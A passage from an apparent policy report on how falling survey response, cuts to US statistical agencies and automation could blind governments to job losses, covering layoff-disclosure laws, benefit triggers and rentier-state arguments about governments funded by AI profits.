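The main US household survey contacts about 60,000 households a month. From 2010 to 2020, the share of occupied households that didn't respond rose from 8 to 18 percent, mostly because refusals tripled (Bernhardt, Munro and Wolcott 2022). In November 2025 the response rate was 64 percent. The employer survey's response rate is about 40 percent, though nearly all participating businesses answer by the third month. Response rates are falling in other rich countries as well.

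Smaller samples make the figures less precise. According to Brookings, a reported unemployment rate of 4.3 percent currently means the true rate is probably between 4.0 and 4.6 percent. If another 300,000 people lost their jobs, the rate would rise by less than 0.2 points, too little for economists to be sure from one month's survey that unemployment had risen.

Bias would be worse. Suppose 64 percent of people respond, and unemployment is 5 percent among them but 10 percent among the rest. The survey would show 5 percent, but the true rate is 6.8 percent. Statisticians correct for characteristics they can see, such as age, but this doesn't help if the people they miss differ in other ways. *Masking Real Unemployment* (Cai and Baker, 2021) reports that nonresponse is about 30 percent for young Black men and 13 percent overall, and that the standard method treats people who don't answer as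 similar to people of the same kind who do.

Most of the evidence, including official studies, suggests that nonresponse bias has been small, and BLS points out that a low response rate is a poor guide to how biased a survey is. One worrying exception is a study that matched the household survey to tax records and found that since 2020 nonresponse has made incomes look higher than they are. The Census Bureau has released corrected weights, which it could do only because the tax records existed.

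### Cuts to official statistics

In 2025 the US government weakened several of its own sources of information. Automation had nothing to do with it.

On August 1, 2025, President Donald Trump fired Erika McEntarfer, the head of BLS, after a report showed weak job growth and revised the two previous months sharply downward. He accused her of manipulating the figures but offered no evidence. Revisions are normal because BLS publishes its first estimates before many employers have responded. A year later, the Senate voted 51 to 47 to confirm Brett Matsumoto, a career BLS economist, to lead the agency (Mutikani, 2026, *Veteran economist, insider Matsumoto wins Senate approval as BLS commissioner*). That morning, BLS had published its largest downward revisions since those that preceded McEntarfer's firing. There is no sign that anyone has manipulated the data, and BLS has continued to report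 bad news.

The Bureau of Labor Statistics' lack of resources is a more serious worry. More than a third of its senior posts were vacant at the start of 2026, and it has cut the sample behind its consumer price index. Most of the 13 federal statistical agencies have lost 20 to 30 percent of their staff since fiscal 2024, according to Nextgov's *Federal statistical system needs help to meet its ‘basic mission’* (2025). The American Statistical Association's *2026 Midyear Update* (2026) still describes substantially fewer staff, less purchasing power and gaps in leadership. The Census Bureau's largest annual survey came out six weeks late in October 2026, and TPM's *A Critical Census Bureau Survey Is in Limbo* found no date for the next release.

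A 43-day government shutdown in the fall of 2025 stopped the household survey, so the United States has no unemployment rate for that October, the first gap in the survey's history. States kept processing unemployment claims because laid-off people still needed their benefits, and economists could add up the state figures themselves. One advantage of administrative records is that they accumulate as long as the program runs.

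*Federal Statistics* (2026), from Congress's auditors at GAO, found that the jobs report generally meets users' needs and that BLS has met its precision targets, but that falling response rates put the report's quality at risk. BLS and the Census Bureau plan to let households answer the survey online from 2027, though officials told GAO that funding problems may delay this. Some of the experts GAO consulted want to use unemployment insurance records to fill in missing answers.

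The Department of Agriculture (USDA) ended its annual food-security survey in September 2025. Since 1995, the Census Bureau had asked about 40,000 households a year, typically in December, questions such as whether anyone had skipped meals for lack of money. The rate of food insecurity had been rising for several years and reached 13.7 percent of households in 2024, the highest in a decade, according to Douglas (2026), in *Analysis-Trump cut to food security survey could make measuring US hunger harder*. But USDA (2025) called the survey redundant, costly and politicized, and argued that food insecurity had hardly changed despite an increase of over 87 percent in spending on food stamps between 2019 and 2023. USDA could make an argument about the trend only because it had 30 years of survey results.

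The survey could not give early warning because its results usually came out the following September. A family that went hungry in January 2024 would first have appeared in the statistics about 20 months later. The survey was useful for showing afterward whether a policy had worked, and the country lost it just as millions of people were leaving the food-stamp program. Other surveys give some idea of how many families lack food. CBS News' *Elizabeth Warren warns of "food insecurity crisis" from SNAP cuts* cites research by the Federal Reserve Bank of New York in which 10 percent of families said they lacked food and their children sometimes missed meals, up from 4 percent in 2020. That increase makes it hard to believe that Rollins's explanation fully accounts for the falling rolls, but these surveys use different questions and samples, so they can't be used to extend the old series.

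As of late 2026, the survey has not resumed. Democrats have introduced bills to restore it. Maine has passed a law to run its own survey, with a first report due by early 2027, and the charity Hunger Free America is using many of the same questions in Maryland.

Analysts at FEWS NET, the famine warning service, combine crop reports, market prices and satellite images to forecast hunger up to nine months ahead, roughly the time it takes to buy and ship food. In 2024 aid officials used its maps to choose which towns in Sudan's Nuba Mountains should receive airdrops. The Trump administration's freeze on foreign aid shut the service in early 2025 for about six months. The service has published nothing on Gaza since fall 2025. In the summer of 2026 it also stopped reporting on Somalia, Afghanistan and Yemen, all countries where the administration had cut aid.

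Jeremy Konyndyk, a former US aid official who now runs the charity Refugees International, told NPR that the administration didn't want its own analysts documenting the damage. The State Department said coverage has always changed with need, access, cost and policy priorities. Either account could explain the pause. After aid groups protested and NPR asked about it, the department said reporting on the three countries would resume in September.

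By late November the future of the whole service was in doubt again. Reuters' *US famine monitor to halt reporting as funding shortfall hits staff* (2026) reports that FEWS NET had canceled its December update and was laying off staff, while the State Department denied that it was closing the service. The United Nations publishes its own hunger assessments, but aid workers consider FEWS NET's the best available, partly because governments in the affected countries have less influence over them. Another organization could take over the forecasts if it found the money and trained analysts. Reconstructing data for the months when nobody collected any would be harder, and forecasters need that data to tell whether hunger is getting worse.

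## How automation could weaken or improve the warning signals

In an ordinary recession, pay, output and tax receipts fall together while unemployment claims rise, so an official who watches only one of these figures can still tell that something is wrong. Automation could stop these figures from moving together. Firms that replace workers with machines may produce more and earn higher profits while total pay falls, and young people who don't get hired may not appear in any of the figures.

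### Two countries with the same fall in wages

Suppose wages fall by 10 percent in two hypothetical countries. In the first, taxes on wages supply 65 percent of revenue, roughly RAND's estimate for the US federal government. If other revenue stays the same, receipts fall by 6.5 percent. In the second, taxes on wages supply only 15 percent of revenue. The other 85 percent comes mostly from profits and land, and it grows by 3 percent because automation has made companies more productive. The second government loses 1.5 percent of its revenue through lower wages and gains 2.55 percent from everything else, so its receipts rise by about 1 percent.

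Workers have lost the same share of their pay in both countries, but the first government has a large revenue shortfall, while the second has had a year of strong revenue.

The 3 percent growth accounts for only a small part of the difference. If other revenue grew just as fast in the first country, receipts there would still fall by about 5.5 percent. At that growth rate, receipts rise wherever wage taxes supply less than about 23 percent of revenue, but most rich countries are far above that level today.

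The warning also depends on which taxes replace those on wages. Most households pay for their shopping out of wages, so a treasury that relied on VAT would still see its revenue fall when wages did. If the second country got 50 percent of its revenue from VAT and consumption fell by 5 percent, total receipts would fall by about 3 percent. The warning disappears only if the government gets most of its revenue from profits, land or the returns of a state investment fund.

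### What else a treasury can see

Besides tax receipts, finance ministries have benefit claims, surveys and payroll records to tell them about wages, and ministers hear from voters. A 10 percent fall in wages would show up in all of these other sources.

As the objection shows, a government could still notice crises without wage taxes. Even a small tax can generate payroll records. The quarterly census of US jobs, for instance, relies on reports that employers file for state unemployment tax, which raises much less than Social Security tax. A government that abolished payroll tax could keep the reporting requirement, though employers would probably lobby against the paperwork.

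A budget shortfall forces someone to find the cause before the next budget. A bad survey result sets no such deadline, so whether officials respond to it depends on their incentives. Claims, surveys and payroll records also miss some of the people whom automation may affect first.

### People who disappear from unemployment claims

Suppose a company in Florida lays off 1,000 customer service workers, all of them claim unemployment benefits, and none finds a new job. Florida pays for at most 12 weeks, so by the fourth month none of them is drawing benefits. In Massachusetts, which pays for up to 30 weeks, the same people would be counted for more than twice as long. The number of people drawing benefits falls whether they have found work or used up their benefits.

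Many unemployed people never appear in the figures for unemployment insurance claims. In 2022 the Bureau of Labor Statistics reported that almost 75 percent of potentially eligible unemployed people had not applied, according to *Why Unemployment Insurance Alone Is Not Enough in the AI Era*, by the US think tank Equitable Growth. Some were unsure whether they qualified, and others gave up on a complicated application. Equitable Growth also says that claims have not risen along with unemployment in 2026.

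New graduates and the self-employed usually can't claim unemployment insurance. Equitable Growth's *What happens to U.S. workers without access to Unemployment Insurance* counts about 1.2 million high school graduates who joined the labor market in 2024, another 1.2 million people who finished a bachelor's degree, and 16.5 million self-employed Americans.

Letting more people claim unemployment benefits would improve the signal as well as help them. In 2020 Congress temporarily let self-employed and gig workers claim benefits, and the share of unemployed people receiving them rose to as much as 88 percent, though it reached only 25 percent in Florida. Equitable Growth mentions proposals for a jobseeker's allowance, a modest weekly payment for people who are looking for work but don't qualify for unemployment insurance. The allowance would give graduates a reason to register, so officials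 could count them.

*Tracking AI-Related Job Loss Using Unemployment Insurance Claims Data in California* (Hyman, von Wachter and colleagues, 2026) tests how well unemployment claims can detect the effects of AI. Claimants in California pick their old occupation from a list, and the study matched each occupation to estimates of how much of its work AI can do. It first checked six large layoffs that employers had publicly blamed on AI. Claims from those employers' workers jumped in the week of the layoffs, and about 58 percent of the affected workers filed within ten weeks. About four in ten had not filed by then, even though the layoffs were well publicized.

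Statewide, claims from the most exposed occupations did not surge between the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 and May 2026, but they rose among some groups. Claims from exposed workers with a bachelor's degree rose from roughly 13,000 a month in November 2022 to more than 22,000 in July 2023, and were still about 16,000 in May 2026. Claims also rose in the San Francisco Bay Area and in technology industries. Hyman and colleagues are not confident that AI caused these increases, because technology companies were also cutting staff they had hired during the pandemic.

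They found no unusual increase among young claimants. This is weak evidence of how young workers are faring, because they often don't know about the benefit or haven't worked long enough to qualify.

### What payroll data show about young workers

The best-known evidence on young workers comes from ADP, which runs payrolls for firms with more than 26 million US employees. In August 2025, three Stanford economists used its records to report that employment was falling among young people in jobs exposed to AI. Their latest update, *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), follows between 3.5 and 5 million workers a month through June 2026.

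Researchers have sorted occupations into five groups by how much of the work a language model could help with. Among people aged 22 to 25, employment in the two most exposed groups has fallen by about 11 percent since November 2022, while in the other three it has grown by about 10 percent. Employment in the exposed jobs is therefore about 19 percent below where it would be if it had kept pace with the other three groups. The gap was 15 percent a year earlier. Experienced workers show no comparable gap, and there is no sign of widespread job loss across the economy.

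Most of the usual signals would not show a change like this one. Companies are hiring fewer young people for these jobs, but departures have not increased, so the decline does not add unemployment claims. Growth in other occupations nearly makes up for the decline, so total employment at ages 22 to 25 is only about 2 percent lower. Because this age group makes up less than a tenth of the sample, the lost jobs equal at most about 0.6 percent of all jobs in the sample.

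Critics mostly accept that young people in these occupations are struggling but doubt that AI is the reason. Iscenko and Millet (2026) call the AI diagnosis flawed. One rival explanation is the 2022 rise in interest rates. *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (Frank, Sabet and colleagues, 2026) found that the decline began too early for AI to explain it. The Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026* (2026) treats low hiring across the economy as a major cause of young graduates' difficulties. The St. Louis Fed's *How Shifts in Labor Supply and Demand Shape Outcomes for Young Workers* tested several such explanations together. It linked about a third of the rise in unemployment at ages 18 to 24 to growing demand for AI skills, according to Higher Ed Dive, a trade publication.

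Brynjolfsson and colleagues answer some of this. The gap between the most and least exposed fifths is still about 18 points after they adjust for each occupation's sensitivity to interest rates. They agree that exposed jobs boomed during the pandemic and then fell back, but by November 2022 these jobs had only returned to their earlier position, and they have lost ground since. Education is harder to rule out as an explanation. Adjusting for the share of graduates in each occupation halves the gap to about 9 points, and in a second sample the gap is no longer statistically significant. The adjustment might remove the effect of a separate problem with graduate hiring, or it might remove part of AI's own effect, since AI is good at the kind of knowledge colleges teach.

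National data point in the same direction, but the size of the gap depends on the source. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed fifths was 13 points in ADP's records but only 2 in the Census Bureau's largest annual survey, where it could be due to chance. In professional, information and financial services, the gap is nearly the same in both sources, at 23 and 21 points. *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (2026) reports that an earlier study by Chandar, one of the three Stanford economists, found no systematic difference in the smaller monthly household survey.

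The best check on the private data uses records that employers must file. Tucker (2026), in *You're (not) Hired*, studied the Census Bureau's matched records of employers and employees. In the most exposed combinations of industry and state, employment at ages 22 to 24 fell by 12 percent over ten quarters, mainly because hiring dropped. Tucker attributes up to a quarter of the relative decline to interest rate policy. The government records support the private data on what is happening to young workers, but they don't yet establish how much of it AI causes. Tucker's records end in mid-2025, a year before the ADP data, and unlike the ADP data they don't include occupations.

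### Private companies control some of the best data

ADP decides who can use its records. The researchers can't publish the underlying data, and ADP may review their paper to protect confidential information. It also helps fund their Stanford laboratory. ADP removes the names of client firms, so the researchers can't check whether the companies that hire fewer young people are the ones using AI.

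A private company can stop sharing its data, as the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, found in 2025. From at least 2018, the payroll company ADP sent it weekly figures that were only a week old and covered 20 percent of the private workforce, according to a letter to the company from Senator Elizabeth Warren (2025). A Federal Reserve governor mentioned the figures in a speech on August 28, 2025. ADP then stopped sending them, shortly before the government shutdown halted the official surveys. Accounting Today's *ADP rolls out weekly US payrolls after halting data to Fed* found no clear reason for the decision.

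ADP now publishes a weekly figure, a four-week average for the whole country that is two weeks old (ADP, 2026). The public has gained some information, but the central bank got finer detail sooner. Axios' *The real trouble with the Fed's jobs data turmoil* (2025) argues that private figures can add to official ones but can't replace them, because companies like ADP earn their money from clients and supply economic data as a sideline.

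AI developers hold another kind of data. Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, publishes an index of the tasks people use Claude for. The index separates tasks that people hand over to Claude from tasks in which Claude assists them. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell most in occupations where people mainly hand tasks over. An occupation one standard deviation higher in this kind of use had 8 to 10 percent less employment growth in that age group. Occupations where Claude mostly assists showed no such pattern. The decline was also steepest in the states where people use Claude most.

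The index shows what people ask an AI to do, which tax offices do not know, but not whether anyone lost work as a result. Claude classifies the conversations, and Claude's users are disproportionately in technology jobs. Anthropic sells Claude, whose effects the index helps to measure, and decides what to publish and when.

| Data | Who controls access | What outsiders can get |
|---|---|---|
| ADP payroll records | ADP | Weekly national estimates, and monthly indicators through Stanford |
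| Claude usage | Anthropic | Occasional summaries by task, occupation and state |
| California benefit claims | The state's Employment Development Department | Monthly tables by occupation group, age, education and region |
| Matched employer and employee records | Census Bureau | Tables by industry and state |
| Layoff notices | Employers write them and state agencies receive them | Notices of large layoffs |
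| Announced job cuts | Challenger, Gray & Christmas | Monthly counts by the reason employers give |

Public agencies hold three of these six sources and can publish statistics without asking a client's permission. For example, the California Employment Development Department updates the tracker tables in *AI and the Labor Market* monthly and makes them free to use. Other states could do the same with claims they already process.

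### Asking employers whether AI caused a layoff

Governments can also require employers to say why they are cutting jobs. Voluntary statements aren't enough, as the private count by Challenger, Gray & Christmas shows. *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job* (Giella, 2026) reports that employers blamed AI for 142,393 announced cuts in the first eleven months of 2026, or 21 percent of the total. Subtracting the AI-attributed cuts through October leaves about 21,000 for November, compared with 1,265 in October. AI's ability to replace people can't have grown more than sixteenfold in a month, so a few large announcements and changes in what companies choose to tell investors probably explain most of the jump.

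Since 2025, New York has required employers to disclose whether AI is behind the large layoffs they must report in advance. No notice cited AI in the first year. Giella points out that either AI isn't driving layoffs in New York or employers aren't reporting it accurately. Michael Goldfarb, an employment lawyer, told her that without clear guidance "a checkbox is only going to be a checkbox". Connecticut began requiring a similar disclosure in October 2026.

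California's law requires more detail. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on September 30, 2026, according to *California Amends its WARN Act (Again)* (2026), from the employment law firm Littler. It applies when an employer already owes 60 days' notice, generally for a layoff of at least 50 people at a site that employs 75. If AI or other automation caused the layoff wholly or in substantial part, the employer must say so at the top of the notice. The employer must also give the number of jobs, their occupations, the work it will automate, and the type of system involved. The state will publish quarterly summaries. National Law Review's *California Expands Cal-WARN Notice Requirements for AI-Related Workforce Reductions* gives January 1, 2027, as the starting date, while Giella gives July 2027.

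The first version of the bill would have required employers to report much more. It covered cuts of 25 workers or a quarter of the staff, whichever was fewer, according to National Law Review's *California Legislature Proposes 90-Day Layoff Notice Requirement Due to Employer's AI Use*. It also required a separate notice when a company permanently stopped hiring for a job because AI had taken it over. The final law dropped that requirement and only requires the state to study the effects on hiring by 2028. Payroll evidence suggests that AI has affected young people mainly through hiring, so employers won't have to report the change that researchers have measured best.

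A duty to report hiring cuts caused by AI would be hard to enforce, though. A manager who would have hired three trainees but hires one may not know how much of the difference is due to AI, and no document records the two jobs that were never created. The number of people a company hires, by age and occupation, would be easier to check than its reasons for hiring fewer. Most employers already report each worker's pay, so adding an occupation code to those reports would give officials something close to the ADP data for the whole country.

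A bill in Congress, the AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act from Senators Mark Warner and Josh Hawley, would require companies and federal agencies to disclose AI-related layoffs to the Labor Department for a public report. It has a House version but is not law. New York's legislature has passed a bill that would require private employers to report how AI is affecting their workforce. In August 2026 its sponsors were urging the governor to sign it, according to the New York State Senate's *Hinchey, Bronson, Labor Coalition Call for Signing of AI Labor Information Act* (2026).

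### Finding poor people through their phones

AI can also find hardship that tax records have never covered. In 2020, Togo's government wanted to send emergency payments to the poorest people in the countryside. Few of them had formal jobs, and the country had no register of household incomes.

Emily Aiken and colleagues describe the solution in *Machine learning and phone data can improve targeting of humanitarian aid* (*Nature*, 2022). They first used satellite images to estimate which districts were poorest. Next they surveyed several thousand people by phone about their living standards and trained a model to predict the answers from phone records, such as calling patterns and mobile money use. The model estimated the consumption of everyone who had registered in the poorest districts. The government paid those with the lowest estimates through their phones, so no official had to visit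 them.

The main risk in such a program is an exclusion error, which means leaving out someone poor enough to qualify. Aiken and colleagues found that the phone method made 4 to 21 percent fewer exclusion errors than choosing people by where they lived, which the government could also have done quickly. If choosing by place missed 60 of every 100 poor people, for example, the phone method would miss between 47 and 58. But the phone method made 9 to 35 percent more exclusion errors than methods that need a full register of households, which Togo didn't have.

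Using phone records to decide who qualifies for aid also has weaknesses. People without a phone or SIM card could not qualify, and they are likely to be among the poorest. The model was trained on a survey taken at one moment, so it may detect long-term poverty better than a sudden loss of income. If people discovered that making fewer calls helped them qualify, some would do so. The records belonged to two mobile phone companies, so the program needed their cooperation.

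Richer countries could use similar methods for people whom payroll records miss. When a contractor loses work, the bank can see within weeks that deposits have stopped, long before the next tax return. Large banks and card companies already publish totals of their customers' spending. Using individual account data to offer help would require the customers' consent or a new law, and many people would reasonably object to the government watching their bank balance.

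### Benefits that start automatically

Better data help only if somebody acts on them, and legislatures can be slow. An automatic trigger is a rule written into law in advance. It starts or extends a benefit when an indicator crosses a threshold, without officials having to decide that there is a crisis.

The United States already has a program, Extended Benefits, that adds 13 to 20 weeks of unemployment benefits in states with high unemployment. According to Equitable Growth, it has played a very small role in past recessions because the triggers that activate it are badly designed. Congress has instead passed temporary extensions nine times.

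A 2025 proposal would replace the triggers. A state would get 13 more weeks, paid for entirely by the federal government, if any one of three conditions held, according to a summary from Senator Bennet's office (2025):

- The state or national unemployment rate, averaged over three months, is at least 5.5 percent.
- The national average is at least half a point above its lowest level in the previous 12 months.
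- The insured unemployment rate, which counts only people drawing benefits, is at least 5 percent.

In October 2026 Senator Ron Wyden introduced a bill that would double the length of benefits to 52 weeks if the jobless rate jumps (CBS News, *As AI layoff fears mount, lawmakers weigh a bigger safety net*, 2026).

All of these triggers would work in an ordinary recession. A trigger tied to output or tax receipts would too, but it would fail if automation raised both while jobs disappeared. Unemployment is a better choice because it measures the harm directly, but each of Senator Bennet's three conditions has a weakness when companies cut jobs slowly or permanently.

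The insured unemployment rate is the weakest warning signal. If a third of unemployed people draw benefits, it reaches 5 percent only when total unemployment is around 15 percent. It also falls when people's benefits run out, so the extra help could end because people had been out of work too long.

The half-point rule would catch sudden job losses but not gradual ones. Suppose unemployment starts at 4.4 percent and rises by 0.03 points a month because firms hire fewer people. It never rises by half a point within a year, so the half-point rule never takes effect. The 5.5 percent rule takes effect only after about three years, when roughly 1.8 million more people are looking for work. If unemployment instead jumps to 5.2 percent in a few months and stays there, the extra weeks of benefits begin. They stop about a year later, even though unemployment hasn't fallen, because the lowest recent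 average is by then also 5.2 percent.

The 5.5 percent rule doesn't have that problem, but it leaves out people who have stopped looking for work. It also relies on the monthly household survey, which contacts only around 1,200 households in the average state, so a state could cross the threshold by chance. The law would also need a provision for months with no figure, such as October 2025.

Lower thresholds would start help sooner, but governments would also pay for more false alarms. Adding indicators may work better. The share of 25- to 54-year-olds with jobs would capture people who give up looking for work, but it can also fall because more parents stay at home, and it leaves out new graduates. Total wages per working-age adult would cover graduates, people who give up looking and people who find only lower-paid jobs. The most complete American wage records arrive about five months late,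 so the United States could use this indicator to keep benefits going but not to start them quickly. Britain gets payroll data within three weeks of the end of each month, so it could use the indicator for both.

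## Whether governments listen less to people they do not tax

A law that automatically extends benefits helps people only as long as legislators keep it. Congress has already let one such program lapse, the wage payments for older workers who lost their jobs to foreign trade. Politicians usually keep promises like these because breaking them has consequences, such as lost votes, a strike or lower tax revenue. Some writers on AI expect those consequences to weaken once governments get most of their money from machines instead of wages.

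### Why governments might need their citizens less

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that governments serve ordinary people largely because they need them to pay taxes, staff offices and fight wars. A government that taxes wages has a reason to build schools, because educated workers earn more. A government that needs motivated soldiers has a reason to grant political rights. Even a dictator needs human police, who can refuse orders. Kulveit and colleagues think this dependence may protect people more than elections do, and that it is easy to overlook because no state has ever been without it.

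If AI systems did most of the work, governments could raise most of their revenue from the companies that own or use them. A government would then lose little money by letting schools decline, and it would risk less by restricting people's rights. Kulveit and colleagues compare such a government to a rentier state, which lives mainly on income such as oil revenue and taxes its citizens little.

In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine (2025) similarly argue that powerful organizations care about people because people make money for them and can threaten their hold on power by voting or revolting. AI that replaces workers would remove the financial reason. The name refers to the resource curse, the tendency of countries rich in oil or minerals to grow more slowly and stay poorer than others. Drago and Laine expect AI to have a stronger effect than oil, because oil states still need people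 as soldiers and officials, and have a reason to prepare them for other work since oil runs out. But Drago and Laine don't consider the outcome certain, because they think cultures and institutions also have a strong influence and change slowly.

They suggest watching where governments get their money. Oil supplies about 30 percent of state revenue in Norway and 75 percent in Saudi Arabia, while corporate tax supplied 11.9 percent of tax revenue in the average OECD country in 2023. Rich countries are still far from relying on capital as Saudi Arabia relies on oil. In the earlier example of a country that taxes labor income at 35 percent and capital income at 20 percent, workers supply 72 percent of the revenue from these taxes when they receive 60 percent of all income. If workers' share of income fell to 55 percent, they would still supply 68 percent of the revenue. For capital to supply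 75 percent, workers' share of income would have to fall to about 16 percent.

The obvious remedy is to tax AI companies and pay everyone an income. Kulveit and colleagues favor progressive taxes on AI revenue but argue that redistribution shifts the burden onto the state. People who had lost their influence over the economy would rely entirely on the government's willingness to support them, just when it needed them less. The government would also gain power over them. Someone whose employer cuts their pay can look for another job, but someone who lives on a state payment has few options if a minister cuts it or threatens to withhold it from protesters. Dorrell, in *Would democracy survive an AGI-supercharged economy?*, notes that such payments needn't be undemocratic, though governments might become more responsive to the companies funding the payments.

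Drago and Laine add that a country that taxed AI companies to support its people might fall behind competing countries that didn't. This objection is weaker if the tax falls only on economic rent.

Citizens who pay no tax may demand less from their government, and rulers may offer less to people whose money they don't need. Research on oil states covers both possibilities together, while experiments with taxpayers have mostly tested the first.

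### Oil and democracy

Political scientists developed the theory of the rentier state to explain why the oil-rich countries of the Middle East had not become democracies. Hazem Beblawi, who edited an influential book on the subject with Giacomo Luciani in 1987, defined a rentier state as one in which foreigners pay the rent, the government receives it directly, and only a few people help to produce it.

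A government funded by taxes on AI would fit this definition only partly. Few people might be involved in producing the income, but in the United States, many of the customers would be American, and the money would go first to private companies, which the government would then have to tax. A state that owned an AI company and sold its services abroad would fit much better.

Ross (2001), in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?*, describes several ways oil could help rulers avoid democracy. They can keep taxes low, so that people make fewer demands. They can buy support with public spending and pay for stronger security forces. Oil production also employs few people, so a country can get richer without many people moving into the industrial and service jobs that some theorists consider important for democracy.

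Ross tested the theory on 113 countries between 1971 and 1997, using a democracy score from 0 to 10. A rise of one standard deviation in oil exports relative to GDP was associated with a score 0.49 points lower five years later. A country as dependent on oil as Nigeria or Kuwait would lose 1.5 points. Farm exports had no such effect, which fits the theory because farming employs many people and most of the export income goes to private sellers.

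The effect was much smaller in richer countries. Ross estimated that discovering an oil field that brings in $10 billion a year would lower the democracy score of a country of 20 million people by 0.93 points if its average income was $800 a year, but by only 0.16 points if its average income was $8,000. Ross saw no visible damage to democracy from large oil discoveries in Norway, Britain or the United States.

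Taxation explained only part of the link between oil and weaker democracy. Countries that raised more of their revenue from taxes on income, profits, goods and services were more democratic, and taking this into account reduced the estimated effect of oil by 17 percent. The association with taxes also disappeared when Ross looked two or three years ahead instead of one. He cites the political scientist John Waterbury, who found little evidence that taxes in the Middle East had led people to demand accountability. Heavy taxes had caused revolts there, but not pressure for democracy.

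Ross's tax measure also includes taxes on company profits, so a state funded mainly by corporate tax from AI companies would count as taxing heavily. His results can't show whether replacing taxes on wages with taxes on those profits would harm democracy.

Haber and Menaldo (2011), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, objected that oil-rich countries may differ from others in ways unrelated to oil, such as their history. Comparing each country with itself over time removes the effect of differences that don't change. Ross had already reported in a footnote that oil no longer had a statistically significant effect when he did this. Haber and Menaldo used data going back to 1800 to study 53 countries that relied on oil or other minerals. Only eight tended to be less democratic when their resource income was higher. The relationship ran the other way in 19, and 26 showed no clear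 pattern. They concluded that there was no resource curse.

*The Big Oil Change* (Andersen and Ross 2014) used the same data to reply to Haber and Menaldo. Andersen and Ross noted that no country produced as much as $100 worth of oil per person before 1918, and that foreign companies kept most of the profits until the 1970s. Governments then took over the industry or negotiated better contracts. By one estimate, their share of oil profits rose from 50 percent in the early 1960s to 98 percent by 1974. After 1980, countries without much oil became democracies at more than twice the rate of oil producers. Haber and Menaldo found no oil curse because oil countries also became somewhat more democratic, but other countries changed much more.

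The result holds when Andersen and Ross compare countries with themselves over time, but its size depends on when they assume the change began. An extra $2,600 or so of oil income per person lowers a country's democracy score over five years by about 1 point out of 100 if the change began in 1980, and by 4.7 points if it began in 1984. They can't prove that the government takeovers caused the change, though the timing fits.

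Their reply supports the idea that control of the money matters, since oil became a problem for democracy only after governments started collecting the profits. But it offers little support for applying the theory to rich democracies. Andersen and Ross write that oil keeps autocracies from becoming democracies and has no average effect on countries that are already democratic. Caselli and Tesei (2011), in *Resource Windfalls, Political Regimes, and Political Stability*, also found that windfalls in democracies have no effect on the political system. Averages can hide exceptions such as Venezuela, which had been an elected democracy for four decades when Hugo Chávez took office in 1999 and then became authoritarian while depending mainly on oil.

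Oil states also differ widely in how they treat their people. Drago and Laine cite the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, who compared Oman and Equatorial Guinea. Both countries earned slightly more than $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014, and the same autocrat had ruled each country since the 1970s. Oman expanded public services and cut child deaths from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, the rate fell only from 263 to 109, and most people still lived in extreme poverty. These figures contradict Irwin and colleagues, who list Oman among the oil states where most people live in abject poverty.

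Eibl and Hertog think rulers build welfare states when they fear a revolt. That would explain why people who pay little tax can still get good hospitals. Drago and Laine doubt this protection would last if governments had AI, because they could use surveillance to detect a revolt early and autonomous drones to defeat it.

### What people do when a government starts to tax them

In 2016, the provincial government in Kananga, a large city in the Democratic Republic of Congo, sent tax collectors door to door for the first time. It chose at random which of the city's 356 neighborhoods they would visit. The collectors registered each property owner, wrote a tax number on the wall of the house and asked for the property tax. In the other neighborhoods, owners were supposed to go to the tax office themselves, and almost nobody did.

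In *The Participation Dividend of Taxation*, Weigel (2020) found that the campaign raised the share of owners who paid from 0.1 percent to 11.6 percent. He then measured whether residents came to town hall meetings about taxes and public spending, or put an evaluation of the government in a drop box downtown. About 16 percent did in the neighborhoods without collectors, compared with about 21 percent in the neighborhoods with them. The average participant spent the equivalent of a day's household income on travel and lost time. Weigel measured participation an average of eight months after the collectors' visits, and the effect showed no sign of fading.

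People who had paid the tax were no more likely to take part than people who hadn't, but registered people were more likely to take part. Many residents came to bargain, offering to pay in the future if the government provided better services. One complained that the government was doing nothing about erosion and asked, "so why should we pay?" Weigel thinks bargaining is the best explanation, though the campaign may also have convinced people that the government was capable enough to be worth talking to.

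The experiment supports the claim about citizens in a poor country with a weak government, but it didn't test whether the government responded by repairing more roads. Weigel couldn't study voting because Congo had postponed its elections indefinitely, according to Development Impact, a World Bank blog. ICTD, a research center on taxation in poorer countries, points out that three-quarters of the people at the town halls were men. It also suggests that taxes people hardly notice, such as those included in shop prices, may have weaker effects.

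Removing a tax may also have a different effect from introducing one. Residents of Kananga had little previous contact with the provincial government, whereas a German accountant who loses a job to software has voted for years, belongs to a health insurance fund and knows which office to complain to. The experiment does not show that such a person would stop making demands after they stopped paying payroll tax.

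A similar experiment in Indonesia, reported in Paler's *Keeping the Public Purse* (2013), involved 1,863 citizens in a public awareness campaign. For some of them the public money came from taxes, and for others it came from a windfall. People were more willing to monitor and punish their government when they paid taxes, according to the Center for Global Development's *Do Aid or Oil Revenue Windfalls Really Undermine Accountability?*. Researchers who later reran the analysis with Paler's data and code could reproduce seven of the eight claims they checked, according to *Keeping the Public Purse*, an entry in FORRT's database of replications.

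The reason may be that people feel tax money belongs to them. Alvarado et al. (2024) tested this in Peruvian districts that receive fees from mining companies. They told residents that the local budget, whose size they held constant, came either from taxes or from mining fees. They also tried to strengthen some residents' sense that the money was theirs, which was easier with taxes than with mining fees. But many people knew little about the taxes they paid, which weakened their sense of owning the money.

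If registration and a sense of ownership lead people to speak up, a government funded by AI profits could keep a small, visible tax on everyone. That would give citizens a reason to ask what they were getting for their money. The tax would do little to change the government's incentives, because a government that doesn't need the money has no reason to bargain for it.

### Norway, Alaska and pensioners

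Norway became rich from oil and remained one of the world's most democratic countries. Its sovereign wealth fund was worth over $1.7 trillion in 2025, more than $300,000 per person. Drago and Laine quote the Norwegian economist Steinar Holden, who doubts that other countries can easily copy this. When Norway discovered oil, it had been a stable democracy since independence in 1905, with little corruption, working courts and a critical press.

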